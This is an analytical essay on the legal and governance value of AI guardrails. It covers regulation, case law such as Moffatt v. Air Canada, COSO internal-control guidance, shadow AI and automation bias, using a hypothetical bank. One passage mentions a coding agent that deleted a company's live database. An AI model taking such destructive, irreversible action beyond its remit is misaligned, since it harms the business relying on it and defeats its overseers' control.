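|---|---|---|
| AI developers' specifications for their own models | 572 | 68.0% |
| Laws on AI transparency | 62 | 32.3% |
| Regulation of financial firms' conduct | 181 | 25.4% |
| Analytical guidance on finance | 163 | 16.0% |

The sources of the conduct rules included the EU's main directive on investment services and the US rule that brokers must act in customers' best interest. Only about 46 of the 181 obligations could be tested on a single output. That count may be too high, because a human expert who reviewed six of the conduct rules that the models had accepted agreed with only four. The expert also agreed with both of the rejections in the sample. The sample is too small to correct the count precisely.

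Only 39.3% of the obligations in Article 50 of the AI Act, which deals with transparency, were testable on one output, although Rhodes and Singer had predicted 60–90%. The low figure is surprising because transparency laws seem to be about what a chatbot tells people. Article 50 requires providers to *design* their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. A guardrail that finds the disclosure in one conversation provides evidence that the design works, but the duty applies to the provider and to the whole system.

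Output checks may address a larger share of the legal risk than the low share of testable rules suggests, because a single duty not to mislead customers might lead to more claims than fifty duties about committees and records. A company can also check some of the other obligations with software that examines its records instead of the chatbot's answers. Still, the figures show that a guardrail tailored to a regulation would leave most of its provisions uncovered.

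Even the testable obligations are hard to score consistently. Rhodes and Singer had three judge models from different companies grade the same stored answers. The judges ranked the AI systems in nearly the same order, but one system's score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the judge. A bank could use such a test to choose between two chatbots, but telling a regulator that its chatbot is "85% compliant" would be much riskier, because another judge might have scored it at 70%.

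The extraction step also sometimes lost qualifications. The expert found that 53 of 56 extracted rules stated the original obligation faithfully, but noted that some of them lacked an exception. Rhodes and Singer point out that this makes systems look less compliant than they are, since a system that correctly uses an exception appears to break the rule. In a guardrail, the same mistake would cause false alarms. For example, a rule extracted from Colorado's duty to offer human review could easily omit that the duty applies only as far as is commercially reasonable.

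Rhodes and Singer, who work for Confidential Core AI, tested AI models, not guardrails, so their work doesn't show how many legal violations a tailored guardrail would catch. On the evidence so far, a company that faces specific legal duties should prefer a tailored guardrail to a general one. But it would still need other controls, as Burt and colleagues argue, because a guardrail alone would not meet most of the obligations in the conduct rules.

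### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in Ontario, visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date of their ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept such requests after travel.

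Moffatt bought tickets at full price and applied for a refund within the 90 days, but the airline would not pay. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss.

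Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called the argument "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

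The airline also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct information on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. The airline's last argument relied on its contract terms, but it never gave the tribunal a copy of them. Fifteen months after the conversation, Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

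The ruling's significance is limited. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and in a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) calls it a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as a small step from earlier cases about companies' liability for pre-programmed tools. The result is therefore less novel but probably more secure, because it rests on the ordinary principle that a business is responsible for what it tells its customers.

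The chatbot's reply would have passed most general guardrails, because it was polite, relevant and free of forbidden words. A grounding check that compared it with the airline's own page might have caught the contradiction. The case doesn't establish whether using such a check would have counted as reasonable care if it had missed the contradiction. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used or how it had tested or restricted it.

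A US case suggests how such evidence can matter. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the host of embezzlement. A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 for several reasons, including that the journalist had not believed the claim. The court also found no proof of negligence, and it considered OpenAI's work to reduce errors and its warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong.

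The two cases don't conflict, because they involved different kinds of claim in different countries. They suggest that precautions can help a company when liability depends on how careful it was, if it can prove it took them. The bank would find it harder than OpenAI did to rely on warnings, since it invites customers to ask the chatbot about their own accounts and fees.

Some lawmakers have ruled out the kind of argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. The Governor of California (2025) announced a law under which companies that develop, alter or use AI cannot escape liability by claiming that the AI acted autonomously. A company whose AI agent sends payments therefore can't defend itself against a claim in California simply by saying that no employee chose the payment.

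### What Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires a risk management system that runs throughout a high-risk AI system's life. The provider, usually the company that developed the AI system, must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The Act allows some risk to remain, but the provider must take measures so that this risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole (European Commission, *Article 9*).

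The article also sets an order of preference. The provider should first eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design, as far as technically feasible. It should then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A guardrail would usually be one of the added controls. If a hiring tool marks people down for gaps in employment, the provider should therefore reconsider that criterion before installing a filter on the tool's written assessments.

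Providers must test their systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A tolerated error rate fits this requirement better than a policy that merely includes the word "never". The article gives no figure for acceptable risk, so providers must decide what is acceptable and be able to defend that judgement to the authorities, much as managers must decide what counts as reasonable assurance.

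These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's briefing attributes the delay partly to the missing standards. A chatbot that only answers questions about a bank's products would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 9 wouldn't cover it even after those dates.

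### Credit for following a risk framework in US law

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives companies some credit for following a risk framework. It prohibits certain uses of AI, such as intentional discrimination in employment and intentional incitement to self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *New AI Risk Guardrails for Companies Emerging With Texas Law* (2026). The state's attorney general must prove a violation, and the law presumes that the company used reasonable care unless the evidence shows otherwise.

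Morgan Lewis' *Texas Joins the Emerging Landscape of State-Level AI Governance* (2025) lists several defences under the state's Responsible AI Governance Act. One applies if another party misuses the system, and another applies if the company discovers the violation through good-faith testing or audits. A third covers systems that substantially comply with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or with a similar framework. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* also treats compliance with the NIST framework as a separate defence.

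The law's wording leaves some doubt about whether following a framework is enough to qualify for the defence. In the passage that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, the clause about NIST ends with the words "an internal review process", which have no clear function if that is enough. They make more sense if a company must both follow a framework and discover the violation through its own internal review. A company that follows the framework carefully but first learns of a violation from the attorney general would have a defence as Morgan Lewis and Davis Polk describe the law, but possibly not on this narrower reading.

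A guardrail alone would not satisfy either reading, because the NIST framework covers how a company governs, assesses and manages AI risks, not just what its software blocks. The defence also applies only to violations of the Texas act, so it would not help a bank in Texas against a customer who sued over a misleading answer about mortgage fees.

California has taken a more cautious approach to audits. On 9 September 2026, its governor signed a law on independent AI auditors (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for approving these auditors, and no company has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failing to meet such a standard won't by itself make a company liable.

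Colorado's new law exempts a chatbot that provides information or recommendations if nobody markets, configures or intends it for important decisions about people, and if an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output for them. The exemption doesn't mention filters, so a bank could lose it by using the chatbot's answers to screen loan applicants, however well the guardrail worked.

### Whether a guardrail counts as a defence

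None of these laws makes a guardrail a complete defence, and its legal value depends on the duty in question. If a customer claims that the bank was negligent, a guardrail can be evidence of reasonable care, especially if the bank can show that it tested the guardrail on similar questions and corrected the mistakes it found. A filter on the chatbot's answers is irrelevant to a claim that the bank failed to send a notice or keep a record.

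A guardrail can also reduce the penalty for a violation. When European authorities set fines under the AI Act or the General Data Protection Regulation, they must consider the technical and organisational measures the company had taken. A guardrail can be one of those measures, although a regulator may give little credit for one the company never tested.

A guardrail's records can also become evidence against the organisation that keeps them. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the law on automated decisions, and companies normally get 60 days to correct a violation that can be cured. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that they lose this opportunity if the violation is known or repeated. If a lender's guardrail reports missing explanations in refusal letters but still lets the letters go out, and nobody reads the reports for six months, those reports may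 be evidence that the lender knew about the violations and let them continue.

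## What other controls and the people in charge must add

A guardrail has no effect on AI tools that nobody has connected to it, however well it works elsewhere. This problem is separate from ignoring a guardrail's reports, as a lender might do after attaching one to its letters.

Suppose a bank's guardrail catches 95% of the improper investment advice it checks, but 20% of the AI-written advice that reaches customers comes from tools it doesn't cover. The guardrail then catches 95% of 80%, or 76%, of all the improper advice. Raising its detection rate to 99% would increase that share to 79%. Extending it to half of the unchecked advice, with detection still at 95%, would increase the share to 85.5%.

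### AI tools that the guardrail does not reach

Some of the unchecked advice may come from "shadow AI", AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. For example, a bank employee might paste a customer's email into a chatbot on her own phone, ask for a reply and send it to the customer. The bank's guardrail would not check the email or the chatbot's reply.

Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten of 25,000 UK workers had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. It also cites a Microsoft figure of 71% for unauthorised use. Different questions probably explain part of the gap, because employees may use an unapproved tool without expecting anyone to object. Microsoft also sells AI tools that employers can approve instead.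 But even at the lower rate, nearly 1,000 people at a bank with 10,000 employees would have used a tool that the bank had banned or would disapprove of.

The obvious response is to block the other tools. Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed managers at 11 companies in Europe and India for *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations*. One company blocked outside chatbots with a firewall, while others admitted having limited control over which tools their engineers chose. The researchers concluded that firewalls are easier to enforce than appeals to trust but may lead employees to find workarounds. Claims Journal reports that Gloucestershire Police dismissed a member of staff who had used personal accounts to get around blocked sites.

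A company can also give its employees a safer chatbot. An aviation company in the study built its own, with separate environments for different security clearances. Developers could not upload documents to theirs, so the company did not have to rely on them to remember the rule. However, this company and a carmaker did little to promote their approved chatbots, largely because of the cost, so some employees may have had little reason to switch. Most of the 11 companies communicated their policies only by word of mouth, email or general announcements. These findings come from only 11 managers, so we can't tell how common these practices are, and employees might have described them differently.

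AI features inside bought software cause a similar problem, except that no employee has to break a rule. If the supplier of the bank's customer database adds a button that drafts replies, staff may reasonably assume that the bank has approved it, but the bank's guardrail still checks only the chatbot.

A supplier can also change the chatbot's model or the judge model after the bank has tested them. The guardrail stays connected, but its measured error rates may no longer apply.

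Attackers can target an AI system without using its chat interface. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled, Costing Companies $6 Million* (2026) summarises a study of 602 organisations that had data breaches. More than 20% reported a breach aimed at an AI model or application. The most common causes, at 27% each, were misconfigured cloud systems and compromised plug-ins, applications or APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data). A check on the wording of a chatbot's answers would not examine any of these.

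### COSO's guidance on generative AI

In February 2026, COSO published guidance on applying its 2013 internal control framework to AI systems that produce text, images or code. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) starts from five characteristics of the technology:

- Its outputs are probabilistic and can be "confidently wrong".
- It is dynamic, because models, prompts and data change often.
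- It scales easily, and so do its errors.
- It has a low barrier to entry, so almost anyone can start using it.
- It can help to govern other generative AI, for example by comparing the outputs of several models.

COSO concludes from the first characteristic that companies should treat outputs as "claims requiring validation". For the bank, this means asking what evidence would confirm each kind of answer. Software can compare a stated mortgage fee with the bank's price list. But no record in the bank's systems can confirm that a fund "would suit" a customer whose debts and plans the bank doesn't know, so the chatbot shouldn't make that claim.

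COSO also recommends a named owner for each AI tool, with the authority to change it and responsibility for the results. The bank might make its head of customer service the owner of the chatbot and a compliance officer the owner of the advice rule. If a customer complains that the chatbot quoted the wrong fee, the employee who hears the complaint then knows whom to tell. Without an owner, the complaint may go to the IT department, which can only confirm that the software is running.

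The guidance extends change control, the practice of approving and recording changes before they take effect, to prompts, thresholds and the documents that a chatbot retrieves. Each change needs a version history, an approval and a plan for reversing it. The person who can change a setting should not also approve the change. At the bank, this would stop a product manager from quietly loosening the guardrail before a launch. COSO also wants companies to reassess the risk of a supplier's update before it affects their operations. The bank therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice, or a way to keep the old model until it has tested the new one.

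COSO recommends that organisations keep an inventory of every use of AI, supported by regular scans or surveys to find tools that nobody has reported. This would help the bank find the new button in its customer database.

Monitoring should combine continuous measurement with occasional deeper reviews. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a legal team uses AI to find termination clauses in contracts. During quarterly monitoring, the team finds that a supplier's update to the text-recognition software has made the results worse, and it restores the old version within 24 hours. The repair is quick, but a quarterly check could leave a bad update in place for almost three months. The bank's chatbot would have about 250,000 conversations in that time, so it needs more frequent checks.

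COSO supports its advice with principles and examples, but doesn't measure how much each control reduces errors. Its advice on change control is still convincing because it addresses a cause of failure that better detection doesn't remove. Many companies don't yet have such arrangements. *Human by Design* (2026), by the British standards body BSI, restates findings from BSI's research on AI failures that 75% of organisations had experienced such a failure in the past year and only 38% had an AI governance programme.

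### Sorting controls by what they do

COSO divides controls into preventive, detective and corrective ones. The table uses a finer division for the investment-advice rule because it makes gaps easier to find.

| What the control does | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| Avoids the use | Sends all investment questions to a human adviser |
| Prevents a violation | Guardrail blocks a draft that recommends a fund |
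| Detects a violation | Staff read a sample of the answers that the guardrail passed |
| Limits the damage | The chatbot cannot place orders |
| Restores the earlier position | The bank cancels an order or returns to the previous model |
| Compensates | The bank repays a customer's loss |

Guardrails mainly prevent violations, though they can also help detect them if an organisation sets them to report without blocking. A company that buys several guardrails may still have nothing that limits or repairs damage. PocketOS would have recovered much sooner after its coding agent deleted its live database if it had kept a recent backup at another provider, even if every preventive control had still failed.

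Companies easily overlook the option of not using generative AI. COSO advises them to ask whether it is the right tool before they assess its risks, because simpler automation is sometimes more reliable. For example, a calculator on a bank's website can work out the fee for leaving a fixed-rate mortgage without generative AI.

IBM's breach study provides some evidence on access limits. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Across the whole study, 40% reported using access controls on AI models and data, so about 60% did not. If both figures measure the same thing, and 21% of organisations had an AI-related breach, only about half of the others lacked these controls:

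(60% − 0.21 × 92%) / 0.79 ≈ 51%

The difference between 92% and 51% suggests, but doesn't prove, that access controls help. The two questions may have differed, and a company that has just suffered a breach is more likely to judge its controls inadequate. IBM also sells security software.

### From one missed violation to a remedy

The other controls matter most when the guardrail has missed something. In this example, a supplier's update makes the chatbot tell some customers that people in their position "usually do well" in a particular property fund, and the guardrail does not block the sentence. Four customers a day receive it, and those who act on it each invest 5,000 euros and lose 500.

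If the chatbot could place orders, half of these customers might agree on the spot, and two customers a day would then lose a total of 1,000 euros. If nobody noticed for 200 days, 400 people would lose a total of 200,000 euros.

Now suppose the chatbot can't place orders. Customers have to open the fund's page, read the risks and confirm the purchase themselves, and only one in eight does so. The loss over 200 days falls to 50,000 euros, even though the guardrail performs no better.

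Finding the error sooner reduces the loss further. The chatbot has about 2,740 conversations a day, and four of them contain the bad sentence. If staff read 50 random conversations a day, they have about a 77% chance of finding the sentence within 20 days.

Finding the sentence helps only if the reader knows what to do next. In a good incident process, the reader tells the chatbot's owner, who switches off answers about investments the same day. Staff then search the logs for similar sentences, identify everyone who received one, and add the examples to the guardrail's tests. If this happens on day 20, ten customers have lost a total of 5,000 euros. The bank can repay those ten and contact all 80 people who received the advice, including any who haven't yet noticed a loss.

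| Controls besides the guardrail | Customers who lose money | Their total loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | €200,000 |
| No access to orders | 100 | €50,000 |
| No access to orders, error found and stopped on day 20 | 10 | €5,000 |
| All of these, plus repayment | 10, later repaid | €0, with €5,000 paid by the bank |

The figures are invented, but each control changes something different: the share of customers who act, the number of days, or who bears the loss. Repayment moves the loss from the customers to the bank, but a customer who needed the money for a house deposit may already have lost the chance to buy the house.

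Many companies would struggle to respond this quickly. Only 47% of businesses in BSI's research have a formal process for AI incidents (Mills, 2026, *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*). ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, found that 71% of organisations had not run an exercise to practise responding to one (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*).

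### What a human reviewer needs

Companies often present a human reviewer as the control that catches whatever the software misses. Whether this works depends on the reviewer's time, information and authority.

Reading all the bank's million conversations at two minutes each would take about 33,000 hours a year, or the work of some 20 full-time employees. Reading only the 30 or so that the guardrail flags each day would take about an hour. But two minutes may not be enough to look up a customer's agreement and compare an answer with the fund's documents. At ten minutes each, reviewing the flags takes about five hours a day, so an employee who also has other work will probably rush the reviews.

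The reviewer also needs information that didn't come from the AI system. COSO's advice on financial reporting considers AI that matches accounting entries to documents. If a manager approves the result from the AI output alone, the company is relying on the AI, but if an employee repeats the matching for all the entries or a sample of them, the company has separate evidence. A bank reviewer who reads a chatbot's summary of a conversation is in the manager's position, because a misleading summary will mislead the reviewer.

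Authority means the reviewer can hold back an answer or stop the chatbot without first persuading the person whose sales targets depend on it. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Stopping a system also takes a working procedure. BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags* reports that in ISACA's poll of over 3,400 professionals, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident.

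Even a reviewer who has all three may accept an automated suggestion without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Experience reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%.

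Training may not remove automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult sound advice from a language model on six cases. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. The experiment compares bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show that doctors would do better with none.

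Neither experiment involved bank staff or guardrails, and an expert diagnosing a patient has a harder task than an employee checking a conversation for a recommendation. But as a simple precaution, the bank can have reviewers record their own judgement on a sample of conversations before they see the guardrail's verdict. This takes time and hides a verdict that is often useful, so the bank may not want to do it for every conversation.

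The bank should also measure how well its reviewers perform. It can put known violations into the queue and count how many they catch, much as airports test security staff by adding images of weapons to luggage scans. If reviewers catch only a tenth of the planted violations, having a person check every flagged answer offers customers little protection.

### Whether guardrails breed overconfidence

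Automation bias concerns a person checking a particular output. A broader worry is that everyone in a company will take less care once it has a guardrail. Managers might cancel weekly reviews of conversations, and staff might paste in data they would once have withheld.

Economists and psychologists have debated the same idea in road safety, where they call it risk compensation. A seat belt makes fast driving less dangerous for the driver, who may then drive faster. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that such behaviour had cancelled out the benefit of US car safety rules. He estimated that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians were killed.

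*Improved Safety Through Technical Measures?* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) reports a similar result for Munich taxis. Taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, and their drivers drove less carefully. However, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that greater seat belt use in the United States reduced deaths among people in cars. It found no significant increase in deaths among people outside cars, though more careless driving should have caused one.

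These results are compatible if people compensate mainly when they notice the protection and benefit from taking more risk. A taxi driver can feel the better brakes and earns more by driving faster. By the same reasoning, the bank's customers are unlikely to change their behaviour because of a guardrail they don't know about. The managers who bought it are more likely to, because they know it is there and want to launch new services.

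A guardrail that stops 95% of violations reduces them to a twentieth, so the bank would have to use the chatbot 20 times as much, with no other change, to offset that reduction. But a single decision, such as letting a chatbot that only answers questions start moving customers' savings, could raise the harm from each violation more than 20-fold. The bank should therefore worry more about giving the chatbot riskier tasks because guardrails are in place than about using it more often.

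*Britain's AI danger zone*, a survey by SAS, which sells AI and data software, puts 32% of UK firms in a group with high trust in AI but few measures to make it trustworthy, and 12% in the opposite group. Guardrails are unlikely to explain the first group's confidence, so trust in AI must have other sources too. The survey doesn't test whether adding safeguards makes firms overconfident, because it didn't follow them before and after they added safeguards.

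A bank could test whether its staff miss more errors in chatbot answers when they know a guardrail has checked them. It could give two groups the same answers, tell only one group about the check, and count how many planted errors each group found. If the informed group found fewer, the bank should at least remove reassuring labels such as "safety checked" from staff screens. The case for keeping the guardrail would still depend on whether it stopped more errors than it caused staff to miss.

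### Accepting the remaining risk

Even with all these controls, some violations will still reach customers, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. The bank should estimate this residual risk, ask who will bear it, and compare the chatbot with the realistic alternative. Human advisers make mistakes too, and a customer who waits 40 minutes on the telephone may give up without an answer.

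COSO expects companies to rely increasingly on several tolerances, such as separate limits for accuracy, data leaks and bias, instead of a single pass mark. The bank then can't use a low rate of wrong fees to excuse a leak of account details. It must also treat some outcomes as unacceptable in all circumstances, because an executive can't make an unlawful practice lawful or waive a customer's right to compensation by signing off on it.

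The chatbot's owner knows the system best, but their bonus may depend on how many queries it handles. It makes sense for the owner to propose accepting the risk, for compliance staff who don't report to the owner to challenge the estimate, and for an executive who can pay for remedies or shut the chatbot down to sign the acceptance. The largest risks should go to the board. The signed statement might read: "Until 30 June, we accept up to 50 missed recommendations per million conversations, provided that the chatbot cannot place orders and the supplier does not change the model." The end date forces a new review of the evidence, and the acceptance ends early if either condition is broken.

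The bank should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the system, because managers under pressure may find reasons to delay. In one of COSO's examples, a company retrains a sales-forecasting model or restores the earlier version if the model's errors exceed the tolerance for two periods in a row. Waiting two periods suits a gradual decline in accuracy, but one confirmed leak of customers' account details should be enough for the bank to withdraw the system.

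To check for recommendations that the guardrail missed, the bank could read a random sample of 10,000 passed conversations each quarter and suspend investment answers if it found three or more violations. At the accepted limit of 50 violations per million conversations, the bank would find 0.5 on average, and would find three or more only about 1.4% of the time. If the rate were ten times higher, it would find three or more about 88% of the time. Reading the sample would take about 330 hours a quarter, which is part of the cost of running the chatbot.

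A plan for withdrawing a chatbot also has to cover who will answer customers. ING has automated three-quarters of its customer queries. A bank that had automated that many and also cut its support staff could not switch its chatbot off for long. It could keep an older version ready, or restrict the chatbot to approved replies while staff investigate.

Companies don't always change their rules after a failure. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a survey of 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe and the Gulf. Four in five said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year, and 40% of those organisations changed their AI governance policy in response. Some of the others may have had sound policies that staff failed to follow, in which case a new policy would have achieved little.

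Before the bank returns a suspended system to service, it needs the same evidence and signatures as for the original acceptance. COSO gives the example of a model that checks expense claims. After the model is retrained, staff must test it side by side with the previous version, and both the control's owner and the reviewers must sign before the new version goes live.
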